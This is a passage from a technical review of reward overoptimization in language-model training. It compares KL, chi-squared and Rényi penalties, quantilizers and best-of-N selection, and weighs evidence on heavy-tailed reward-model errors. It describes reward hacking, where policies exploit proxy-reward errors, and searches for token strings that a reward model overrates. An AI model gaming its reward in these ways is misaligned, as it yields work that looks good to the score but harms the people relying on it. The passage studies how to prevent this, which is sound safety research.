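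E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ K · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends only on α and θ. Applied to the proxy reward, this rules out unlimited growth at any fixed budget. For the tail e^(−√x), the possible gain grows like the square of the divergence, whereas the Cauchy-Schwarz bound grows exponentially in it.

Theorem 5.2 gives a much weaker bound than Cauchy-Schwarz when the divergence is small. With the tail e^(−√x) and order 2, K is about 4.9, and the theorem's bound exceeds 40 even when the policy is identical to the reference. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is zero in that case and only about 1.5 at a Rényi divergence of 0.1 nats. Theorem 5.2 gives the better bound only above roughly 14 nats.

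The sub-Weibull condition implies that every moment is finite, so the theorem does not cover power-law tails, such as those of the Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom that Kwa and colleagues use to illustrate their result. A χ² budget does limit inflation for that distribution, because its variance is finite, but this follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz bound rather than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues' statement that a Rényi budget prevents catastrophic Goodhart holds for the tails they assume but not for heavy tails in general.

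They also apply the theorem to best-of-n sampling, whose Rényi divergence is at most

(1/(α − 1)) · ln(n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)).

The expected reward then grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ). For the tail e^(−√x), the largest of 1,000 values averages 58 and the largest of 60,000 averages 136. With an x⁻² tail, which the theorem doesn't cover, the averages are 56 and 434. Inflation is still limited at each n, because best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely.

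Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. Their conclusion is correct about how fast the proxy reward can grow, but it does not imply that further selection helps. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues, true reward usually peaked and then fell.

### Capping the density ratio

As α grows, the exponent 1/(α − 1) in the optimal policy tends to zero, so in the limit every response above the threshold gets the same factor. The limiting policy is Taylor's quantilizer, which samples from the top-scoring fraction q of the reference policy's responses.

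MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the cost guarantee. If each response has some hidden cost that is never negative, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times the reference policy's, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof takes one line, because the density ratio never exceeds 1/q:

E_π[cost] = E_ref[w · cost] ≤ (1/q) · E_ref[cost].

The positive part of the reward error is one such cost, so a finite mean is enough for the bound.

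Taylor also proved that no other method does better with the same guarantee. If a policy makes some response more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted model does, all the harm might come from that response, and the guarantee fails. Among policies that stay within the cap, the one with the highest proxy reward gives the best-scoring responses as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none, which is what a quantilizer does. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality result the important part of the work, since RLHF already has a penalty that keeps a model near a trusted one.

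The guarantee doesn't imply that quantilizing is worthwhile. Suppose the proxy reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reference policy's expected hidden cost is k. The top 10% of responses average 1.75 on the proxy, but their expected cost can be as high as 10k, so their guarantee is better than the reference policy's only if k is below about 0.19. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 0.91 to the average proxy reward and 90k to the maximum expected cost, so it improves the guarantee only if k is below about 0.01. The forum post *when to use quantilization* points out that imitating the reference policy is best for many reward functions.

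The guarantee also depends on hidden costs being nonnegative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds a hidden reward to the proxy and assumes only that its average under the reference policy isn't too low. If the hidden reward can be arbitrarily large in both directions, every policy other than the reference may do arbitrarily badly. For example, suppose the hidden reward is −M for the top-scoring half of responses and +M for the other half. It averages zero under the reference policy and −M under a ½-quantilizer, for any M. A density cap therefore needs a limit on the average magnitude of the errors, not just on their average.

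Carey tested quantilizers on two control tasks and a pinball video game. They beat reinforcement learning on the proxy in all three. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on one control task substantially beat plain imitation, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

MIRI notes that quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games. Picking from the top 10% ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of choices 10¹⁰ times as likely, so the guarantee for the whole sequence is almost useless. The same problem arises with a language model if developers cap the ratio for each token or turn instead of for the whole response or conversation.

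### Whether true reward rises

All these bounds limit proxy inflation, but a policy with little inflation may still have a lower true reward than the reference policy. The change in true reward is a covariance:

J(π) − J(π_ref) = E_ref[(w − 1) · r*] = Cov_ref(r*, w).

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for exponentially tilted policies and uses it to predict, from the reference policy's responses alone, the effect of training. A divergence budget limits how much w can vary but doesn't determine whether w tends to be larger for better responses, so the covariance of w and r* can have either sign. The paper's estimate of this covariance requires an average of r* weighted by exp(r̂/β) to be finite, which rules out most heavy-tailed proxies.

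Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add the assumption that Liu and colleagues later adopted, a positive correlation ρ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that true reward then rises whenever

gain in proxy reward > σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ².

If the error is independent of true reward, σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²) equals σ_error, so the condition requires the proxy gain to exceed the largest possible inflation.

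Suppose true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the independent error has the x⁻³ tail. At a χ² of 1, a policy whose proxy reward has risen by 1.2 must have gained at least 0.33 in true reward. If its proxy reward has risen by only 0.8, the bound allows a loss in true reward. The theorem also doesn't apply to tails of x⁻² or heavier, because the correlation is undefined without finite variances.

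Inflation bounds are upper limits on error, so a policy further from the reference need not have larger errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a larger budget can raise the maximum error even when the policies actually within reach avoid the responses where that error occurs. In that case, a tight budget gives up improvement without preventing any harm.

If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, training that raises the success rate to 50% produces a χ² of about 249. The earlier exploit, which goes from one in a million to one in a hundred, has a χ² of 100. Any χ² budget that blocks the exploit therefore also blocks the improvement. A cap of 1,000 on the density ratio would block the exploit, whose ratio is 10,000, and allow the improvement, whose ratio is 500. But if the reference policy solved the problem only once in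 a million attempts, the same cap would limit the success rate after training to one in 1,000.

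## Whether reward-model errors are heavy-tailed in practice

The upper tail of the reward error under the reference policy determines whether a KL budget is enough or developers need a χ² budget or a cap on the density ratio. Real scores always have a maximum, so in practice it matters whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the errors well over the range that optimization can reach. Measurements so far mostly suggest light tails, but nearly all of them are of the proxy reward rather than the error, and they don't extend far into the tail.

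### How to measure a tail

The simplest way to check for a heavy tail is a quantile plot, which plots the sorted scores against the values expected at the same ranks under a reference distribution, such as the normal. The points form a straight line if the scores follow that distribution, and bend upwards at the right-hand end if the scores have a heavier upper tail. A tail can be heavier than normal and still be light, so the exponential distribution is a more relevant reference here.

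The Hill estimator measures how heavy a power-law tail is. It averages the log ratios of the k largest scores to the next largest one:

ξ = (1/k) · Σ ln(X_i / X_(k+1)), summed over the k largest scores.

The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest scores to the next largest. For a tail of x^(−a), this average estimates 1/a. Suppose the five largest scores are 40, 20, 14, 12 and 10. With k = 4, the logarithms are 1.39, 0.69, 0.34 and 0.18. Their average is 0.65, so a is about 1.5. The standard error is roughly the average divided by √k, or 0.32, so a could easily be anywhere from 1 to 3. A χ² budget limits inflation for a tail of x⁻³ but not for x^(−1.5), so four scores aren't enough to tell whether the budget would work. A larger k reduces the noise but includes ordinary scores that don't follow the power law. Analysts therefore try many values of k and look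 for a range where the estimate is stable.

Bradley-Terry reward scores have no natural zero, so the estimate depends on an arbitrary offset. Adding 100 to all five scores above lowers it from 0.65 to 0.10. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by fitting a curve to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. The fitted shape is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential tails and negative for tails that stop at a maximum. With 100 scores above the threshold and a true shape of zero, the standard error is 0.1, so an estimate near zero would not rule out a tail of x⁻⁶. Even a true shape of zero doesn't guarantee a light tail, since the tail e^(−√x) has shape zero but is heavy enough to defeat a KL budget.

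The bigger obstacle is that a sample can miss rare, extreme errors. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with 10,000 from a distribution whose tail behaves like x^(−1.5). The normal draws span less than 10, while the heavy-tailed draws include values around 400. A heavy tail is easy to see when it shapes the whole distribution like this. But suppose a reward model gives an enormous score to one response in a million and is otherwise well behaved. A sample of 30,000 responses has only a 3% chance of including such a response, and without one, plots of the scores would show no sign of the problem. Training could still raise that response's probability to 1% with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats.

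### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models: an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each beginning with five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

The small model's scores for random tokens looked normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores for text written by Llama. For the Llama text, the exponential plot bent downwards, as it does for a light tail, and the Hill estimate never stabilized.

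Starling's scores for random tokens gave ambiguous evidence about the tail. It was heavier than a normal distribution's, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the highest scores. Taken at face value, 0.20 means the tail decays as x⁻⁵, which would make a KL budget ineffective but not a χ² budget. Kwa and colleagues consider the estimate consistent with a light tail. This is reasonable, since even a standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed, gives about 0.13 when the estimate uses the top 1% of values.

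They give more weight to the Llama text, because the heavy-tail theorem concerns scores under the reference policy and nobody would use random tokens as a reference policy. However, Llama generated that text by continuing five random tokens, so it is not much like answers to real prompts.

Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences directly, with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. Its log probability under Llama was −1,339.70. Suppose a policy gives this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL is then approximately

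0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and its average score rises by 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.026. (The paper prints a wrong sign in both calculations, but its final figures are correct.) If scores were normal, keeping only the top-scoring responses would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations at the same KL. To gain even one point per nat, the sequence would have to score more than 1,300 points above average.

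This result offers limited reassurance because the search maximized the score without regard to probability, so it wasn't designed to find natural text. The string it found has a log probability of about −10 per token, roughly the same as tokens picked at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. The 13.35 nats is also the KL for producing one exact string, whereas a policy can exploit many similar responses, and the KL depends on their combined probability. Even an ordinary answer is very improbable as an exact text. If its log probability averaged −1 per token, giving a particular 133-token answer 1% of the time would require a KL of about 1.3 nats, though answers of that kind might already be common. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered only part of the space and can't rule out a tail heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart.

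### Later measurements

Later samples of ordinary responses also look light-tailed. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined nine sets of scores that an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave to a small Llama model's work on competition math problems. The distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but the top 20% of each closely matched a normal tail. This match is only weak evidence about the top millionth of scores. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially for their main test.

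*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy" in a different sense from the heavy-tail theorem. It estimates the tail separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and finds everything from light to heavy tails. It rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that a score falls within u of the maximum with probability u^(1/κ). A larger κ means a heavier tail, in the sense that scores near the maximum are more common. At κ = 0.1, about one response in 1,000 scores above 0.5, while at κ = 1 half of them do. All these distributions are bounded, so they are light-tailed in the theorem's sense.

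*Best-of-Tails* is therefore not evidence for catastrophic Goodhart. It does show that the distribution of scores varies greatly between prompts, so a pooled sample could hide a few bad prompts. Hsu and colleagues caution that their estimates are noisy with fewer than 50 responses and that the estimator can be wrong when a distribution has several peaks.

In an appendix to their paper on best-of-N sampling, Huang and colleagues took one school math problem and plotted the scores that four reward models gave to about 20,000 responses, separating correct answers from incorrect ones. They didn't estimate a tail index, but the plots show that ARMO-RM, the largest of the four models, gave its highest score to a correct answer, so best-of-N with a large enough N would solve that problem.

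The smallest of the four is an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, which is also how Kwa and colleagues describe their small light-tailed model. On the full set of school math problems, using this reward model to choose the best of 8,192 answers from Mistral 7B lowered accuracy by 12% relative to a single answer. With ARMO-RM, accuracy rose by 64%. Scores that look normal evidently do not protect against overoptimization.

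Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this can happen. Suppose correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed scores, but correct ones have the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger standard deviation. In a small sample, the higher mean usually wins. In a large one, the top score usually comes from the group with the wider spread. The changeover occurs at roughly

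n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, the formula gives e⁸ ≈ 3,000 samples. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, it gives only about 7. Accuracy eventually falls to zero in both cases, even though neither has a heavy tail. Yano and colleagues note that this is the point where the two groups' top scores are about equal, not exactly where accuracy peaks.

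The tail can also change during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy under strong pressure to exploit an unmodified reward model, with a KL penalty, the policy's scores developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This doesn't show that the tail was heavier than exponential, and it concerns the trained policy rather than the reference policy. The heavier tail would matter most for developers who periodically replace the reference with the current model, because the trained policy's tail then becomes the reference policy's tail.

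### When the proxy's tail reveals the error's tail

For the reward error to exceed x, either the proxy reward must exceed x/2 or the true reward must be below −x/2, so

P(error > x) ≤ P(r̂ > x/2) + P(r* < −x/2).

If the proxy reward has a light upper tail and the true reward has a light lower tail, the error must have a light upper tail. Kwa and colleagues use this reasoning to infer light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores. They acknowledge that the proxy can be light-tailed even when both the error and the true reward are heavy-tailed, but they consider this unusual.

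Heavy-tailed errors may be less unusual when responses can do serious harm. If a reward model overlooks a destructive command in an otherwise good answer and gives the answer an ordinary score, the error is about as large as the harm, but it doesn't show up in the distribution of scores. A KL budget would then limit the proxy reward but not the loss of true reward.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about that lower tail. It fitted curves to the severity of mistakes made by 21 open-weight language models. For 17 of them, the best-fitting curve was not exponential, which the paper treats as a sign of a heavier tail. But the severity scale had only eight levels above zero, so these data can't show how bad the rarest mistakes are.

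A heavy-tailed proxy reward doesn't imply heavy-tailed errors, because the heavy tail may come from the true reward. One can attribute the tail to the error only if the true reward is known to have a light upper tail, for instance because it is bounded.

### Where heavy tails are plausible

Rewards measured in money are the clearest candidate for heavy-tailed errors, as in the stock-trading example, and Kwa and colleagues think that future rewards based on other real-world outcomes could have them too. If recorded profit is exactly what the developers want, the error is zero and the heavy tail of profits does no harm. Harm can arise when errors grow with the amounts involved, as when a trading simulator lets an agent buy without limit at a wrong price. Other open-ended measures, such as downloads or views, could have the same problem if a few outcomes are far larger than the rest and the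 count can be wrong by similarly large amounts.

If a pass-or-fail check is the proxy and the true reward is also 0 or 1, the error can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it cannot be heavy-tailed. Overoptimization can still occur with bounded errors. Hsu and colleagues used the correctness of math and multiple-choice answers as the true reward and a learned score between 0 and 1 as the proxy. In many of their settings, accuracy under best-of-N first rose and then fell as N grew.

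Using a faulty check as the proxy can also lower accuracy. Suppose 60% of the reference policy's answers are correct, and the check passes 20% of all answers, half of which are correct. Restricting the reference policy to passing answers lowers its accuracy to 50%, at a KL of ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats.

### What measurement would decide the matter

Developers would need to know the distribution of reward errors for each prompt under the reference policy, including errors on the rare responses that training can make common. They could then calculate how much reward inflation a KL or χ² budget allows, without classifying the tail as heavy or light.

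Importance sampling could sample much further into the tail than direct sampling. Developers would train a policy against the proxy, sample from it, and weight each response by its reference probability divided by its trained probability. If training has raised a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, 10,000 samples will contain about 100 copies, each with a weight of 10⁻⁴. Direct sampling would take about 100 million responses to produce as many. People or a more reliable evaluator would then have to judge the highest-scoring responses, because the errors can't be identified from the scores alone. The method can't detect exploits that the policy didn't learn in training.

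For best-of-N, a simpler measurement is enough. *Whether or Where?* (2026) plots the average true reward at each quantile of the proxy reward, and this curve determines the average true reward of the selected response for every N. Suppose true reward averages 0.8 for responses between the top 1% and the top 0.01% by proxy reward, but only 0.2 for those in the top 0.01%. The response with the highest proxy reward then has an average true reward of about 0.74 when N is 1,000 and 0.42 when N is 10,000.

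The result of best-of-N sampling depends only on how the proxy ranks responses, so rescaling the proxy's scores without changing the ranking has no effect, even if it makes the scores heavy-tailed. The result of KL-penalized training also depends on the sizes of the scores, so developers who train that way need to measure those too.

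## Whether a stronger divergence beats a well-tuned KL penalty

A few outputs with very high proxy scores can dominate KL-penalized training, and a stronger divergence limits how much probability they gain. Theory shows that this helps in the worst case. In experiments, methods based on χ² or Rényi divergence degrade much less than KL when the coefficient is too small or training runs too long, but there is little evidence that they reach a higher true reward than a KL penalty with a well-chosen coefficient.

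### What a fair comparison requires

Comparing two penalties at the same β is misleading because a stricter penalty should delay overoptimization even if its divergence has no other advantage. χPO's penalty is β·KL plus (β/2)·χ², so it is at least as strict as DPO's for every policy. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so at a fixed β every order above 1 is also at least as strict as KL.

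In the four-response example, the χ² policy leads the KL policy by 0.31 when both use β = 0.1, but by only 0.08 when each uses its best coefficient. About three-quarters of the 0.31 lead therefore came from the choice of coefficient.

One can also compare policies at equal distance from the reference. In the example, the best χ² policy gets a true reward of 0.42 at a KL of 0.63 nats, while the KL-penalized policy at the same KL gets only 0.29, so the shape of the penalty matters as well as its strength. But the result can depend on how distance is measured, because each penalty's optimum has the highest possible proxy reward at a given value of its own divergence. Comparing each method at its best coefficient avoids this problem, provided that both get the same number of tuning attempts and the same access to true-reward measurements.

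*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) offers a good experimental design for this comparison, although it doesn't test χ². It compares a new reinforcement-learning algorithm with PPO by training both at many KL coefficients and plotting final reward against final KL. Their curves were very similar on both datasets, and the remaining differences looked mostly like noise. A test of overoptimization would need to plot true reward instead of the reward model's score.

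### χPO against DPO

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. The reference policy was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that could already summarize, and GPT-4o judged each trained model's summaries against a baseline. The two methods shared a learning rate and other settings. The table gives win rates, with standard errors over three random seeds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

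| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

Both methods did best at β = 0.05 after one epoch, where the difference between them is well within the error. χPO's advantage appears with longer training and becomes very large at the smaller β. The experiment therefore shows that χPO tolerates weak regularization and long training, but not that its best result is better.

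The table may understate DPO's best performance because it uses only the final model from each run. When Huang and colleagues evaluated models every 250 steps over two epochs, DPO peaked after about half an epoch, with high variance between seeds, and then declined. A developer who kept the best checkpoint would avoid much of that decline. The table also has no β above 0.05, and a larger β might have let DPO train for longer before declining. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ by only a factor of ten.

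Still, tolerance helps a developer who can't measure true reward and so can't tell when DPO has peaked. Across the six settings, χPO's win rate stayed between 48% and 57%, while DPO's ranged from 0.5% to 56%.

It is less clear how much of this tolerance comes from χ² itself. Five of the six settings used the weaker version of χPO with the fourth root of the density ratio. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference in KL at the same β, as expected from a stricter penalty, and there is no comparison at equal KL. The theoretical case against a tuned KL penalty depends on prompts that need different coefficients, but TL;DR contains only one kind of task, so its prompts may not vary much in this way.

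### Rényi penalties on heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi divergences from order 1 (KL) to order 10, using the artificially heavy-tailed rewards described earlier. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A 0.5-billion-parameter model supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward on 128 held-out prompts.

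Gold reward collapsed under KL but not under orders 2 to 10. Under those orders, it typically rose and then levelled off, and higher proxy reward still went with higher gold reward.

However, β was 1 in every run, so the KL penalty was always the weakest. It was also very weak relative to the rewards. The eighth-power transformation turns a score of 3 into 6,561, so raising the probability of such a response from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 66 to the average proxy reward. The penalty rises by only 0.08 under KL and 4.6 under order 2.

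Even a policy that always gives the same response receives the same penalty under every order, equal to the negative log of that response's reference probability. For a 128-token response with an average log probability of −1 per token, the penalty is 128 nats, far below 6,561. The optimal policy would therefore favor responses with extreme scores under all ten orders, so the stability of the higher-order runs must depend partly on how training worked in practice. For instance, standard GRPO rescales the scores within each group of responses to the same prompt. In a group of four, the size used here, no rescaled score can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above average, so the penalty has far more influence than it would against the raw scores.

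A comparison with KL penalties across a range of coefficients is missing. In an additional test, Zhang and colleagues added heavy-tailed noise to the reward and found stable training under orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, but they reported no KL run with this noise.

They also trained a policy to find strings of tokens that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrates. This test is more realistic because the extreme scores came from a real weakness in the reward model. Under KL, the score kept rising while a separate reward model's rating of the text rose and then fell. Under orders 2 and 4, both rose, then the separate rating flattened. β was again 1 throughout.

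*ARMOR* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a larger KL coefficient would have been enough. It examines reinforcement learning in the phase where overoptimization appears, with KL coefficients as high as 1.0, and concludes that reverse KL isn't enough for training that is both stable and improving. Larger coefficients reduced the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much more slowly. A high forward KL means that the trained policy has made some of the reference policy's usual responses much rarer.

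A χ² penalty might not solve that problem. If a policy stops giving a response entirely, that response adds only its reference probability to χ², whereas it makes the forward KL infinite. A failure of the KL penalty is therefore not necessarily evidence for χ².

### Choosing among sampled responses

In their paper on best-of-N sampling, Huang and colleagues compared it with InferenceTimePessimism, their χ² method for selecting a response without further training. They used school math (GSM8K) and competition math (MATH) problems, and math and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each prompt, they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them.

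The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini. Its columns correspond to four reward models, in order of size.

| Task and method | OpenAssistant | Gemma | Llama | ARMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, χ² | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| MMLU, χ² | −0.7 ± 4.8 | 14.3 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 5.6 | 21.1 ± 5.6 |
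| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 16.2 ± 6.4 |
| MATH, χ² | 3.4 ± 3.8 | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 41.5 ± 4.3 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

The χ² method has the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the error ranges overlap in all but one, GSM8K with the smallest reward model. The comparison also favours the χ² method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. When they varied N on GSM8K with that reward model, best-of-N improved and then declined, while the χ² method with a tuned β did not decline. A smaller N would therefore have narrowed the gap.

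Huang and colleagues suspect that the gaps are small because every answer is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case. They expect larger gaps if the true reward also depends on whether the reasoning is correct.

Best-of-N is only an indirect stand-in for a KL penalty. Hsu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by including soft best-of-N. This method samples from the N responses with weights proportional to exp(r̂/β), which approximates the KL-penalized optimum. They used the same three benchmarks and four reward models, with N up to 1,024. They also tested general instructions from AlpacaFarm, with another reward model as the true reward.

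Both forms of best-of-N typically overoptimized as N grew. The χ² rule didn't, but it stopped improving early and missed gains where the reward model was reliable. Hsu and colleagues' method, Best-of-Tails, uses a divergence intermediate between KL and χ². Its order depends on the estimated tail of each prompt's scores, and is about 1.5 for a typical tail. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than the χ² rule and still avoided the decline at large N, which suggests that no single divergence is best for every prompt.

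The χ² rule's early plateau may be partly due to how Hsu and colleagues define it. Their formula weights each response in proportion to its proxy reward and omits the threshold λ that appears in the exact solution. Suppose two equally likely responses score 1 and 0.5. Their formula gives the better one a probability of two-thirds, whatever the coefficient β, while the exact χ² solution gives it a probability of 1 once β is 0.25 or less. A χ² rule with the threshold could therefore take much fuller advantage of a reliable reward model.

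### Penalizing states instead of actions

In "Correlated Proxies", Laidlaw and colleagues consider agents that take many steps. They define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that is positively correlated with the true reward and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy gets. Reward hacking in this sense is a failure of the guarantee against loss relative to the reference policy. The definition does not cover regret against a better policy.

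Liu and colleagues describe and test a method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the average proxy reward. This is the same multiple that the proxy gain has to exceed in their theorem. The method computes χ² between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each combination of situation and action, with less weight on later visits. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions the two policies choose in each situation.

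Two policies can have a small KL per step and still differ greatly in the states they reach. Suppose the reference policy makes an irreversible mistake with probability 0.1% at each step, and training raises this to 1%. The KL between their action choices is only about 0.014 nats per step, but after 100 steps the trained policy has a 63% chance of having made the mistake, compared with 10% for the reference policy. A penalty on occupancy captures this accumulated effect.

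Laidlaw and colleagues report that their χ² penalty on occupancy prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions in four realistic settings, including RLHF. The usual analysis of RLHF treats a whole response as one action, so penalizing occupancy is the same as penalizing actions. In settings with many steps the two differ, so a fair test has to separate the benefit of using χ² from the benefit of penalizing occupancy.

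Liu and colleagues' less favourable pandemic result doesn't show whether KL would have done better, because their own alternative also contains a χ² term.

### Equal distances in robot planning

The clearest comparison at equal distance comes from *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), which studied simulated robots that search for good actions using a reward model learned from preferences. At each step, the planner generates 256 variations on the plan of a policy that imitates earlier behaviour, scores them, and carries out the first action of their weighted average. Exponential weights correspond to a KL penalty, and weights of max(0, score − threshold) correspond to a χ² penalty.

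For each task, Bakshi and Bose plotted true return against √KL between the planner's weights and equal weights. Results for the exponential and χ² rules fell near the same curve, though only loosely. A curve fitted to the exponential results alone predicted the χ² results to within 16–57% of their spread. Bakshi and Bose conclude that χ² helps mainly by keeping the weights closer to equal. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the gold score depended only on the KL reached, whatever the penalty coefficient.

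The next table gives true returns. The fixed-coefficient rows use a very small coefficient, so the planner relies heavily on the learned scores. The reward model learned from simulated labels in one drawer task and from a person's labels in the other.

| | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, simulated labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
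| Equal weights | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Exponential weights | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| χ² weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| χ², average of five reward models | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| χ², calibrated coefficient | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

At the same coefficient, χ² weights clearly beat exponential weights only on the cheetah. Calibration made a much bigger difference on the three arm tasks. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of proposed plans by true return, used the ranking to estimate how well the reward model's scores correlate with true return, and set the coefficient from that estimate. With human labels, this procedure always resulted in no search, so the result equals that of equal weights. The comparison has no calibrated exponential rule, so it can't show whether calibrated χ² beats calibrated KL.

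Using half of the 500 simulated drawer labels on the planner's own behaviour also raised the return under exponential weights from 504 to 834, but switching to χ² weights did not help.

These results have limited relevance to language models. With 256 proposals, no plan's weight can rise by more than a factor of 256, and the KL can't exceed about 5.5 nats. This planner therefore can't produce anything like the earlier ten-thousandfold increase, for which KL and χ² give very different values.

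### Estimating χ² for long responses

A practical objection to χ² is that density ratios for long responses are huge and noisy. A response's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a normal distribution is a reasonable first approximation. If the KL is K nats, the log ratio has mean K over the trained policy's responses, and its variance must be 2K for the reference probabilities to sum to one. The coverage coefficient C, which is 1 + χ², then equals e^(2K).

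Under this approximation, the table shows how many responses a developer would need for a standard error of 10%.

| KL (nats) | C | Responses to estimate KL | Responses to estimate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 200 | 640 |
| 2 | 55 | 100 | 5,400 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 40 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 490 million | 20 | 49 billion |

A small sample usually underestimates C because it misses the rare responses with enormous ratios. At a KL of 10 nats, the median ratio is about 22,000, while the average is 490 million. A χ² penalty estimated from small samples would usually be far too weak and occasionally enormous.

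Higher Rényi orders are harder still to estimate. Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens and estimated the divergence on 16 prompts. Under the same approximation, a policy with a KL of 1 nat has an order-10 divergence of 10 nats. The usual estimate can't exceed the largest log ratio in the sample, which averages about 3.5 nats for 16 responses. Their plots may therefore show distances that are much too low for high orders.

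The objection applies less to χPO and InferenceTimePessimism. χPO needs only the density ratios of the two responses in each training pair, and InferenceTimePessimism can compute its threshold from reward scores alone. But χPO still has trouble with very large ratios. If each of 500 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the response's ratio is about 4 × 10¹⁰, and the gradient grows in proportion to that ratio. Taking the fourth root reduces the ratio to about 450 but also weakens the penalty.

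Clipping is another remedy, but how much it weakens the penalty's protection depends on the reward's tail. Suppose developers clip log ratios at 5, as in the earlier example of Tang and colleagues' method, so no ratio counts as more than 148. At β = 0.1, the χ² penalty on a response then can't exceed about 7.4. That still outweighs any reward between 0 and 1, but it hardly matters if the proxy gives a response 6,561 points. Clipping therefore removes much of the protection against heavy-tailed errors, which might be the reason for using χ².

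### An experiment that would settle the question

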